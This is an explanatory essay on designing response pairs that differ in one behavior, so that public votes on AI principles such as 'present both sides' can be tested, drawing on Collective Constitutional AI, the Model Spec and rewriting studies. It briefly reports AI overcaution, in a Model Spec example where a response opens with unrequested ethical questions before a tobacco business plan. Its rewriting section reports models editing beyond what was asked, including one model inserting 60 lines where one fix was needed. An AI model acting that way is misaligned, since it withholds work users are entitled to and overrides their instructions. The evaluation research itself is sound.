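# Designing response pairs that test a single endorsed principle for AI behavior

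## Why ordinary response pairs do not test a principle

Public consultations on AI behavior ask people how an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, should act. Participants usually vote on short statements, for example "The AI should present both sides of an issue." If enough of them vote for a statement, it becomes an endorsed principle. Developers can use these principles to train the language model that writes the assistant's responses.

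People may support a principle such as "present both sides" in the abstract and then find the resulting answers evasive or long-winded. To learn what they think of the behavior, a designer can show them two responses to the same question, one that follows the principle and one that does not, and ask which is better. This works only if the responses are otherwise alike. Most response pairs in AI training and evaluation differ in many ways, so a preference between two such responses is weak evidence about any one principle.

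### From votes to labels

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a public consultation whose results were used to train a model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into AI. They recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, including one about balancing both sides on controversial political issues. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that could not be used in training, which left 275.

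To choose among these, the researchers used group-aware consensus, a measure that rewards agreement across camps. An algorithm sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted; here it produced two. For each statement *s*, the measure multiplies the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group *g* agrees:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If everyone in one group agrees but only 40% of the other, the score is 0.40, even if the first group is large enough to give the statement a comfortable overall majority. The cutoff was 0.723 because that let through 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution (the written list of principles) that Anthropic already used for Claude. Choices like this are open to argument, and *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer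 da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) still calls it unclear how to determine a constitution fairly with broad public input.

Before training, Huang and colleagues edited the statements that people had voted on. Participants had separately asked for information on all sides of a question or political disagreement, for all sides of a situation, and for balance between both sides of the political spectrum. The researchers merged these into one statement calling for "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". They then rewrote each statement to fit the template "Choose the response that...", so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced 75 principles. The one about balance is number 23 in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

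The new wording turns a standard into a comparison. If neither response shows all sides of a situation, both fail the original statement, but the response that comes closer still wins under the instruction.

The training method needs instructions in that form because it works by comparing responses. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) first have a model criticize and revise its own harmful answers, then train a model on the revisions. That model writes two responses to each prompt (the user's message). A second model, the feedback model, receives a multiple-choice question containing the prompt, both responses and one principle drawn at random. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label for that pair. Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 labeled pairs this way, one per prompt, and combined them with 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness to train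 a preference model, which scores individual responses. That score is the reward in the last stage of training.

The same model wrote both responses in each pair, and nobody wrote either one with a particular principle in mind. The prompts came from attempts to provoke harmful content, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. Huang and colleagues used the same harmful prompts for the public constitution as for Anthropic's own, and they say that prompts tailored to the public principles might have worked better. If both responses refuse to hack the wifi network, neither has opposing sides to present. If the feedback model draws the balance principle for that pair, it still returns a label, perhaps a near-even one, but what decides the label has little to do with what the voters wanted.

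Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how far the trained model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, says earlier work had not investigated adherence to specific principles. The participants in Huang and colleagues' study also did not see any responses. Huang and colleagues suggest that examples of model behavior would have helped people connect abstract principles to what a model does.

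### What a choice between two responses records

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a pairwise comparison as a prompt, two responses, and a mark for the better one. Researchers often prefer these comparisons to scores out of ten, which *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes as less robust.

The usual way to turn many such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score *s* and makes the chance that a rater prefers A to B depend only on the gap between the scores:

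$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If the gap is zero, the chance that a rater chooses A is 50%. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.449), or about 69%. The calculation also works in reverse, so if 69 of 100 raters choose A, the estimated gap is 0.8. Elo scores, which are used in chess, are the same model on another scale. Huang and colleagues had raters compare the model trained on the public constitution with the one trained on Anthropic's, and found a gap of 22 Elo points on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, that corresponds to raters choosing the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time.

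What comes out for each pair is a single number, the gap. It has no separate entries for the reasons behind it.

### The basic-income example

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of criteria that members of the public wrote or rated for particular prompts. One prompt is "would universal basic income help the us economy?", where universal basic income means a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. One criterion for this prompt calls for arguments on both sides. The clause to test is "present arguments for and against". A clause is a part of a statement that prescribes one behavior, which a response could follow or break independently of the other parts.

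Here are two invented responses. Response A is the complying response, the one that follows the clause:

> Great question, and one that economists still argue about! Supporters say a regular payment would reach people who tend to spend it, which could lift demand, and would give workers room to retrain or start a business. Critics reply that the taxes to pay for it could slow growth, and that some people might work less. The evidence is still thin. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people a basic income in 2017 and 2018 and saw only a small change in employment, and Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. I'm happy to go deeper into any of this if that would help you!

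Response B is the contrast response, the one that does not:

> Yes, it probably would. A regular payment would reach people who tend to spend it, which would raise demand. It would also help workers retrain or start a business.

Suppose 69 of 100 raters choose A. It is tempting to report that the public, having endorsed balance as a principle, also likes it in practice. But a rater who chose A may have had any of these reasons, or several together:

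- They wanted to read arguments for and against.
- They wanted a fuller answer, and A is more than three times as long.
- They liked the friendly opening and the offer of more help.
- They trusted A because it mentions Finland and Alaska.
- They liked the admission that the evidence is thin.
- They oppose basic income and were rejecting B's "yes".

Only the first is about the clause. The others are plausible, since other criteria in the same dataset include using data from real pilots, giving thorough detail and citing examples of where basic income has existed before. Votes for B are just as hard to interpret, because someone who firmly believes in presenting both sides might still pick B because it is short and answers the question.

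A feedback model that labels this pair using a principle has a similar problem. Response A is plausibly better under principle 23 (balance), but also under principles 26 (grounded in facts), 31 (helpful to the user), 42 (acknowledges more than one correct answer) and 46 (friendly). The feedback model would give the same label whichever of the five it drew, so training on that label does not teach balance in particular.

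Simple arithmetic shows how badly the vote can mislead. Suppose a response's score is the sum of the points raters give it for each feature. The table splits the 0.8 gap between A and B in two ways.

| Contribution to A's lead over B | Raters care about balance | Raters care about other things |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments on both sides | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Length | 0 | 0.4 |
| Warmth | 0 | 0.2 |
| Named evidence | 0 | 0.4 |
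| Total gap | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of raters choosing A | 69% | 69% |

In the right-hand column, raters slightly dislike being given both sides, and A still wins by the same margin. A thousand more raters would make the 0.8 more precise but would not show how much each difference between the responses contributes to it.

Using more pairs might help if the other differences favored the complying response about as often as the contrast response, because they would then average out. For this clause, they probably would not average out. Arguing two sides takes more words than arguing one, so the balanced response will tend to be longer, and the average across pairs will still include the effect of length.

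Telling raters to ignore everything but balance does not help either. They would then report which response is more balanced, which the designer already knows. To find out whether people want the balance, the designer has to ask raters which response is better.

Research on existing preference data runs into the same ambiguity. Findeis and colleagues cite evidence that raters sometimes favor assertive or grammatical answers over truthful ones. In their own method, a language model reads a set of choices and proposes principles that would explain them, and they stress that the resulting list is not unique. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested this approach on three datasets and found that lists with substantially different content could reproduce the choices equally well. Even with a fixed list, much depends on how someone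 weighs the principles against each other. They compared having a language model read all the principles and pick a response with counting each principle that applied to the pair as one vote. The two procedures chose the same response in only about 73% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

A single principle can also be read in more than one way. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked responses, and the researchers used a model to rank the same responses by OpenAI's written rules. The researchers note that a rule about fulfilling requests from any point on the opinion spectrum allows several readings, which can produce different rankings. When a developer trains a model on human choices, the model can also learn unintended reasons for those choices along with the intended ones. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues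 (2026) warn that models trained to score responses can pick up labeling artifacts and unintended biases.

### The isolated pair

The target behavior is the one respect in which two responses are meant to differ, which here is whether the response gives arguments on both sides. An off-target difference is any other difference that could affect ratings, such as length or warmth. An ordinary pair is two responses sampled from one or more models without controlling how they differ. An isolated pair is two responses to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the target behavior.

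A designer trying to isolate the principle in the basic-income pair could start by keeping response A and replacing B. The new B would have the same greeting, remark about thin evidence, two examples and closing offer as A. It would replace A's sentence about critics with one of similar length, in which supporters add that a steady income could improve people's health and that simpler rules could make welfare cheaper to run. The designer would also have to cut the phrase "one that economists still argue about" from the opening line of both responses, because it reveals that there is another side.

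If raters now preferred A by 69 to 31, the table's entries for length, warmth and named evidence would be close to zero, and most of the 0.8 would be due to the target behavior. The definition says "as nearly as possible" because some differences come with the behavior. The critics' arguments may be better or worse than the ones that replaced them. A one-sided answer also has to take a side, so a rater who opposes basic income can still vote against the contrast response because of its conclusion. The designer can partly check for this by writing another contrast response that argues only against basic income and seeing whether the balanced answer beats both.

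## Turning an endorsed statement into one testable difference

The clause in the basic-income pair was short and fairly clear, so writing the contrast response mostly meant replacing one sentence. Many endorsed statements are harder to work with. Number 11 in the public constitution calls for help with users' questions and for information given "in the most thoughtful, truthful, and honest manner". If a designer simply asks a language model for one response that fits this statement and one that does not, the two will differ in at least three ways. To get from such a statement to a usable pair, a designer can take six steps:

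1. Split the statement into clauses.
2. For each clause, write down what a reader would see in a response that follows it.
3. List the rival readings of the clause and give each its own pair.
4. Choose what the contrast response does instead.
5. Choose prompts on which following the clause changes the answer.
6. Write the difference as a one-sentence editing instruction.

### Splitting the statement

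Two clauses are separate if a response could follow one and break the other. A prompt helps in checking this. Suppose a user writes:

> I've finished my first novel! It's 240,000 words and I'm about to send it to literary agents. Is that length okay?

Agents usually look for first novels of around 80,000 to 100,000 words. If a writer asks whether a manuscript more than twice that long is acceptable, replying only that some successful first novels have been longer is truthful but not honest, because it leaves the writer with the wrong idea. Replying "No, that's more than twice the usual length" is truthful and honest, but not very thoughtful. So "thoughtful", "truthful" and "honest" are three separate clauses. Helping users with their questions is a fourth, though almost any real answer does that.

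The statement has this many parts because Huang and colleagues made it by combining two others. Anthropic's constitution had 95 distinct ideas, and one principle could contain several. To match that number, two people independently split the public's statements into ideas and settled their disagreements by consensus. Three people then merged the duplicates so that an idea would not get extra weight in training just because several participants submitted it.

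One of the two originals was "AI should assist users with their questions, providing thoughtful and truthful answers". The other was about helping people with information "in an honest manner". Merging them made sense for training, but the result is harder to test. Nobody voted on the combined sentence. People who agreed with the statement about honesty were not voting on thoughtfulness, and the word "most" appears in neither original. A designer should start from the statements that people voted on, which Huang and colleagues published next to the merged versions.

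Even an original endorsed statement can have two parts. Survey researchers call a question about two things at once double-barreled. Pew Research Center gives the example of asking how much confidence people have in President Obama "to handle domestic and foreign policy", and recommends two separate questions. Someone who agreed with "thoughtful and truthful answers" may have cared only about truth. Splitting the statement afterwards can't recover what that person meant, but separate response pairs, one for each behavior, can show which of the two people like when they see it.

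A language model can split a statement into separate principles, though somebody should check the result. Bell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split up the values that people had written for AI. One person wanted friendly and uplifting conversation, no "vile or unethical responses", memory of past conversations, and respect at all times. The published split has three principles, but it leaves "friendly and uplifting" as a single principle and omits respect.

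### Saying what a reader would see

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes "Be honest" as a good value but not a complete decision procedure. It proposes a test for a usable rule: one person should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another person recognizes as clearly following or breaking the rule.

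"Honest" fails that test, partly because it refers to a speaker's intentions and a rater sees only text. For the novel prompt, the designer could instead write: "The answer tells the writer that the length will probably count against the book." Two people checking for that will nearly always agree.

OpenAI's own evaluations use notes of this kind. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, picked out 225 clauses of the Model Spec and wrote 596 prompts to test them, each with a short rubric (a note on what counts as compliance in that case). In one prompt, a developer has told the model to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. Under the rubric, only a single haiku complies. To check the rubrics, the researchers wrote hypothetical responses, had people label them compliant or noncompliant, and compared those labels with the grades a model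 gave using the rubric. Where the two differed, they checked the rubric, the model's grading and the human label for mistakes.

Sometimes a designer can't turn an endorsed statement into one testable difference. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes "most worthwhile" and "most acceptable", both from the public constitution, as too vague to give clear guidance. Designers need to treat clauses like these separately.

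### Rival readings

Even after splitting, "honest" could mean several things in an answer to the novelist:

- The answer contains nothing false. This is the same as "truthful", so it needs no pair of its own.
- It does not leave the writer with a false impression.
- It admits what it can't know, such as how a particular agent will react.
- It gives a frank opinion, even an unwelcome one.

"Thoughtful" could mean considerate of the writer's feelings, alert to what the writer will need next, or carefully reasoned. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same point about "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They warn that asking the same rater twice won't reveal these differences, since someone can apply their own meaning consistently.

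He and colleagues measured how often readings diverge. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution into rules and had five language models judge whether responses from real conversations complied with each. Their measure of disagreement is the entropy of the verdicts:

$$D = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

Here *P(y)* is the share of judges giving verdict *y*. If all five agree, *D* is 0. A four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of cases.

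Clifford and colleagues found that when two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair of responses, they agreed about which response it favored 72% of the time. But a model asked the same question again gave the same answer only about 81% of the time, so different readings of the principle explain only part of the disagreement between models.

He et al. also borrow an observation from law that vague drafting can help a bill pass, because each legislator can vote for the meaning they prefer. The same could happen in a Polis consultation. If half the participants took "honest" to mean frank and half took it to mean free of falsehoods, the statement would score well with both opinion groups without showing that they agreed on any one behavior.

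Their remedy is to rewrite an ambiguous rule until different interpreters reach the same verdict. That is useful for training, but in a test of what the public endorsed, it would mean choosing a reading for the voters. The designer can avoid that choice by giving each reading its own response pair. To limit the number of pairs, the designer can drop a reading if no plausible response would pass under it and fail under another.

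### Choosing the contrast response

Pew Research Center notes that when a survey offers fixed answers, which options it includes and how it describes them can influence what people pick. In a response pair, the other option is the contrast response, which the designer can write to omit the behavior, show less of it, show the opposite, or follow what an intelligent opponent of the principle would recommend.

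The table shows these choices for the basic-income question. The balanced response has one sentence on what supporters say and one on what critics say. Each row except the last gives a possible replacement for the critics' sentence, and the last row gives a possible replacement for both sentences.

| Contrast | Replacement text | What a win for the balanced response would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "They add that a steady income could improve people's health, and that simpler rules could make welfare cheaper to run." | Raters would rather hear both sides than more of one side. |
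| Weaker degree | "They add that a steady income could improve people's health, though critics worry about the cost." | Raters want the opposing case developed, and a brief mention is not enough. |
| Opposite | "There are no serious arguments against it, and people who oppose it haven't understood it." | Raters prefer balance to contempt for the other side. |
| Dissenter's alternative | "On balance the effect would probably be small, because people in the trials so far worked about as much as before." | Raters prefer a survey of the arguments to a reasoned verdict. |

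A report could put all four results under the heading "people prefer responses that present both sides", even though they would mean very different things.

The opposite needs the most care because it easily becomes a caricature. The sentence in the table is rude and false, and raters will mark it down for both. If these flaws lower its score by 2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, 88% of raters will choose the balanced response even if they don't care about balance at all. If they mildly dislike balance, by half a point, 82% still will. The designer could have predicted that the balanced response would win before recruiting anyone, so the vote provides almost no evidence about the principle.

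Omission is usually the best starting point because it changes the least. However, few people would defend an answer that gives one side's arguments and stops. Someone who votes against "present both sides" probably thinks an assistant should weigh the evidence and say where it points, and only the dissenter's alternative shows raters that view. Testing with this alternative is less pure, because the two responses differ in whether they reach a conclusion as well as in whether they set out both cases. But it is closer to the choice a developer faces, so it is worth testing an important principle with both pairs.

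Some existing work contrasts responses that reasonable people would defend. For *Collective alignment*, OpenAI prepared three responses to each prompt to cover different realistic opinions about how best to answer, and added a fourth from GPT-4o. The Model Spec also has such examples. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response supplies the plan, while the violating response begins with ethical questions to consider before drawing one up, which many people would think responsible.

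### Positive and negative wordings

The public constitution has two principles about self-harm. Number 18 favors the response that least encourages users to harm themselves or others. Number 27 favors the one that most discourages self-harm, and it rules out responses that show users how to do it. Suppose a user writes that everything feels pointless, and a response is sympathetic but doesn't mention self-harm. That response complies with number 18, so the contrast would have to encourage self-harm, which nobody should put in front of raters. The same response is the contrast when testing number 27, and the complying one urges the user to get help.

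In general, a response can follow a prohibition by doing nothing, so the contrasting response has to do what is prohibited, and such a response tends to lose badly. A positive clause requires the response to do something, so the contrasting response can just leave that out. When Huang and colleagues merged duplicates, they kept "The AI should not lie" separate from a statement that the AI should be "reliable, honest, and tell the truth". The contrasting response to the novelist would contain a falsehood if it tested the first statement, but could be entirely true and omit the bad news if it tested the second.

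Researchers disagree about which wording works better. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues for prohibitions, reasoning that people can check them with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a response contains instructions for making weapons. Such a check would help a designer confirm which response complies, but many prohibitions are less clear-cut. He and colleagues point out that a rule about minimizing harm might cover only physical injury, or might also cover hurt feelings and damaged reputations.

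*C3AI* found mixed evidence on whether positive or negative principles work better. When a model used principles to choose between responses, the odds that it matched the human choice were 1.27 times as high for positive principles as for negative ones. That is roughly the difference between matching 55% and 61% of the time. However, models trained on a constitution did better on negative principles. The researchers labeled 185 existing principles as positive or negative instead of wording each one both ways, so the principles' content may explain some of the gap.

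A designer should still keep the wording that people endorsed, leaving a prohibition as a prohibition and testing the positive version as a separate clause. The training format can blur this distinction because its template turns "should not" into "least". Automatic conversion also introduces errors. *C3AI* used a model to convert its 185 items and corrected about 21 by hand.

### Choosing prompts

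A question about the capital of France, like the request to hack a neighbor's wifi, has no opposing sides to present, so a choice between two answers to it can only reflect chance or differences unrelated to the principle. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which people rate replies to a routine greeting. These raters have no real basis for a preference but give one anyway because the task requires it.

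Including prompts on which the clause makes no difference makes a real preference harder to detect. Suppose 69% of raters choose the complying response when the clause makes a difference, and 50% do when it doesn't. If it makes a difference on only a fifth of the prompts, the overall figure is 0.2 × 69% + 0.8 × 50%, or 53.8%. The margin above 50% falls from 19 points to 3.8, so detecting it takes about 25 times as many ratings.

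Clifford and colleagues call the share of pairs to which a principle applies its coverage, and they let the model applying the principles answer "not applicable". A designer can screen prompts similarly by asking whether one sensible answer could follow the clause and another could break it. Guo and Wolfe had at least one researcher review every prompt for realism and whether it meaningfully tested its clause. The haiku prompt passes because the user asks for three poems. If the user had asked for one, a model that obeyed the developer and a model that ignored the developer might have written the same thing.

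The designer will usually have to write a response that violates the clause, rather than search logs of ordinary conversations for prompts where a model broke it. Bell and colleagues observe that principles models already follow seldom come up in people's reactions to ordinary responses.

The prompts should also include cases where the principle might work badly. Presenting both sides is attractive for a question about basic income, but much less so for "Was the moon landing faked?" Huang and colleagues put that question to the model trained on the public constitution, which includes the principle about reflecting all sides. The model answered that the landings were real and explained the evidence. Many people who voted for balance would presumably approve. A designer who tests only contested policy questions won't learn where those people want balance to stop.

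### Writing the specification

The last step is to describe the difference in one sentence that an editor, human or machine, could carry out. For the novelist, using the reading of "honest" on which an answer must not leave a false impression, the complying response might be:

> Congratulations on finishing! Agents usually look for first novels of around 80,000 to 100,000 words, so many will probably turn yours down for its length. I suggest asking a few readers for comments before you send it out.

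The contrast response keeps the opening and the advice:

> Congratulations on finishing! Some very successful first novels have been longer than yours, and agents do take on long books when they love the writing. I'd ask a few readers for comments before you send it out.

Everything in the contrast response is true, and someone who thinks a first-time writer needs encouragement could defend it. It is also more cheerful, which is hard to avoid when the target behavior is delivering bad news. The full specification fits in a small table:

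| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement voted on | Help people with information in an honest manner |
| Clause and reading | Honest: does not leave the user with a false impression |
| What a reader would see | The answer says that the length will probably count against the book |
| Contrast | Dissenter's alternative: true but encouraging |
| Editing instruction | Replace the sentence about what agents usually look for with true statements about long first novels that succeeded, and change nothing else. |
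| Claim under test | People prefer an unwelcome warning to accurate encouragement |

The instruction specifies the text to change and doesn't mention honesty. "Make this less honest" would let the editor decide what "less honest" means, and a model might add a false word count when the designer wanted an omission. If the instruction can't be written without a second, unrelated change, the clause probably still has two parts and needs to be split again. The designer should write down the claim before collecting any ratings, so that a win over accurate encouragement isn't later reported as a win over lying.

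Statement 11 needs seven of these specifications: one for "truthful", three for "honest" and three for "thoughtful". Each additional contrast or prompt adds a pair.

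## Generating two responses that differ in one respect

In the specification for the novelist, only one sentence changes. Designers still have to produce the two texts, and they usually have a language model write them. The table lists six ways to do this, ordered from least to most control over the result.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What else varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | The same prompt, sent more than once | Responses that differ by chance | Almost anything, and the target behavior may not vary at all |
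| Joint generation | One request for several responses with diverse values | A deliberately varied set | Content, emphasis and tone |
| Separate prompting | The same prompt with two opposite instructions | One response per instruction | Side effects of the instructions, plus chance |
| Hand curation | A pool of generated responses | A set that people chose and labeled | Whatever the curators did not check |
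| Single rewrite | A finished response and an editing instruction | The original and an edited copy | Unrequested edits, in one response only |
| Double rewrite | The edited copy and the reverse instruction | Two edited copies | Unrequested edits that depend on the direction of the change |

### Independent sampling

A language model picks each token (a word or part of one) at random from the likely candidates, so sending it the same prompt twice usually gives two different responses. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks unlikely tokens more often.

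To make their training pairs, Bell and colleagues had one model answer each of 4,000 prompts twice, at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, then asked GPT-4.1 mini which answer better fitted a principle drawn at random. GPT-4.1 mini failed to choose in only about 25 cases for each of the two constitutions they compared. As with the request to hack a neighbor's wifi, the fact that it chose an answer doesn't mean the two answers differed in the respect the principle describes.

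If left to chance, the target behavior may also not appear at all. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested this for values in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The researchers, most of them at Meta, chose 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or help talking to one's mother, and prepared responses expressing different values for each. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked a favorite response for 20 of the prompts, and 21 language models answered the same prompts freely.

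Most of the response sets varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in an international survey of values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

People in all five countries varied widely on both dimensions, but the models did not. In English, all 21 models gave almost only secular-rational and self-expression responses, a range that matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. When the researchers drew responses from each model in sets of four, an average of only 15% of the sets contained at least one response with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. Raising the temperature did not reliably help. A designer testing a principle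 about respect for tradition would therefore go through six or seven sets to find one complying response.

### Asking for several responses at once

Zhang and colleagues got much more variety by asking one model for all four responses in a single request, a method they call negatively correlated sampling. They asked for responses "that represent diverse values" and didn't name any. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%. A model can avoid repeating itself only if it can see the responses it has already written.

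They then trained models to favor a particular value, using either independently sampled or jointly generated responses. Models trained on independent samples, even samples from 21 different models, expressed the value hardly more than before. Models trained on jointly generated responses from a single model beat their untrained versions in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. Meta later used joint generation for Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people.

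This is good evidence that joint generation produces variety, but producing variety is a different aim from isolating one difference. For variety, the responses should cover as many views as possible, even if they also differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply hopes that the user's faith will bring them strength, and another reminds them that healing takes time. A rater might pick the second because they don't want religion in the answer, or because they prefer advice to good wishes.

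The two aims can conflict. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) assembles sets of Reddit comments to test whether a model can predict what a community will like. It rejects any comment whose similarity to another in the set is 0.8 or higher, and it discards sets that don't span more than one category of sentiment and more than one of popularity. The two responses to the novelist share their opening and their advice, so a filter like this could well reject them as too similar.

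A designer can request both responses together and name the one factor on which they should differ. The template in *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), a study of how to control models' behavioral styles, asks for two options at opposite ends of the chosen factor. Both must be "reasonable, competent, and naturally tempting", and neither may add a compromise or extra recommendations. Rules like these help keep the contrast response from becoming a caricature. But the model still writes each option from scratch, with its own rationale, so it may argue one better than the other.

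### Prompting each response separately

Another approach is to send the prompt twice with opposite instructions, for example "present both sides" and "argue for one side". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PopAlign*, compared three versions, using broad instructions to write good or bad answers. The simplest labels the prompt with a short instruction to be helpful and harmless, or the reverse. The second adds examples of good or bad answers. In the third, the model plans how to write a good or bad answer before writing it. To check the results, the researchers had GPT-4 pick the better response in a sample of pairs. It picked the intended one 75.5% of the time with labels, 76.5% with examples and 91.5% with planning.

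These figures measure how strong the contrast is, not how narrow it is. Wang and colleagues also made pairs by giving the same prompt to a model with 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 6 billion, without asking for any difference between the responses. GPT-4 preferred the larger model's response in 88% of those pairs. A designer could get a lopsided vote from either method without knowing what caused it.

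Separate prompting works better for a broad training goal, such as helpfulness, than for a single clause. A model told to argue one side of the basic-income question might also leave out Finland and Alaska, drop the friendly ending or write half as much. Instructions about style can also affect how helpful an answer is. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) points out that making pairs by adding guidance such as "respond in a kind way" doesn't ensure that the two responses share their other attributes.

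### Curating by hand

People can also pick responses from a larger pool. For their survey, Zhang and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.3 write four answers to each prompt for each of four value dimensions. Each answer was two or three sentences long, and the four reflected different perspectives on the dimension. The researchers looked for the dimension that suited the prompt and gave the most clearly distinct and equally plausible answers. They kept three of its four answers and labeled each as balanced or as one end of the dimension. Participants saw these three and a default answer, which the model wrote after being asked only to be brief.

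Keeping the answers short and plausible removes two obvious reasons for preferring one of them, but others remain, and the survey provides some indication of how much they matter. Participants had four options and chose the default answer 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Most default answers leaned toward secular-rational or self-expression values, which may explain part of their appeal, but participants could often have chosen a curated answer with the same leaning. Perhaps they preferred the default because a model asked to show a perspective writes something more mannered than a model that just answers the question. Zhang and colleagues left choices of the default answer out of their main analysis, and they acknowledge that participants may have considered things other than the values under study.

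You could isolate the target behavior by searching a pool of freely written answers for the two that are otherwise most alike. The pool may not contain a close enough pair, so the remaining methods start from a finished response and change it.

### Rewriting one response

In a single rewrite, a model receives a finished response and an instruction to change only one attribute. The original and the rewrite form the pair. The topic, structure and examples carry over, so the two differ much less than two responses generated separately would.

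Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, did this on a large scale. They sampled comments from 680 Reddit communities and had Llama 3 405B, a large Meta model, rewrite each one at five levels of a single attribute, then did the same for other attributes. There were 19 in all, including formality, humor, verbosity and respect for tradition, with 340,000 rewritten comments for each. If $A_k(y)$ is how strongly a text $y$ shows attribute $k$, then a rewrite $y'$ that should show attribute $a$ at level $l$ has to satisfy

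$$A_a(y') \approx l \quad \text{and} \quad A_k(y') \approx A_k(y) \ \text{ for every } k \neq a$$

while keeping the core meaning. The second condition depends on separability, the assumption that a writer can change the target behavior without changing the other features of the text.

The example that Li and colleagues publish changes much more than supportiveness, the attribute it is meant to vary. The comment is about a symptom that people rarely discuss. The least supportive version is a 57-word rant with "NO ONE" in capitals, the middle version is a flat 18-word statement, and the most supportive is a gushing 49-word message that opens with "omg". Length and formality both change a lot, although verbosity and formality are among the attributes that should have stayed the same.

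Li and colleagues also trained small models to distinguish higher from lower levels of each attribute, and the models were right at least 98.4% of the time. This confirms that the levels differ, but a model that only detected "omg" might also do well on the test.

Newer models still change more than they should. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked only for grammar edits significantly altered the meaning of people's essays. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had models from three providers rewrite personal stories. The rewrites had fewer first-person pronouns and function words (such as "the" and "of"), longer words, and more punctuation. Telling the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced these changes by about a third but did not change their direction.

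The smallest sufficient edit can sometimes be known exactly for computer code, though not for ordinary prose. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 working programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair. They then measured how much models changed beyond that repair, roughly as a fraction of the program's length. The excess averaged 0.195. Adding a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced it to 0.131, again a drop of about a third. Newer and larger models did not consistently make smaller edits. GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines into one program that needed only a single line corrected. Models may behave differently with prose, but a designer shouldn't assume that a capable model will make a minimal edit just because it is told to.

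Some unrequested changes affect qualities that principles address, such as how certain a statement sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how five families of models rewrite scientific and medical text. Most of the models raised the certainty of a statement more often than they lowered it, and instructions reduced this tendency but didn't remove it. In the novelist's pair, such a model might turn "many will probably turn yours down" into "many will turn yours down", making the warning blunter than the designer intended.

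Precise instructions should help limit the difference to one respect. For example, *VoirDire* (2026) shortens Yelp reviews by prompting a model to remove "redundancy and filler only", keep every fact, number, name and claim, and add nothing.

An even safer method is to ask the model for only the replacement sentence and paste it into the original, so the rest of the response stays identical. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar edit for math problems that come with a sentence of opinion. The edit replaces or deletes that sentence and leaves everything else unchanged.

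Pasting works for the novelist because the whole difference is in one sentence, but it doesn't work for a behavior that appears throughout a text. In the same study, changing the gender of a text's subject meant changing pronouns, nouns, titles, first names and even names inside email addresses. Claude Opus made those edits, and Claude Sonnet then judged each one.

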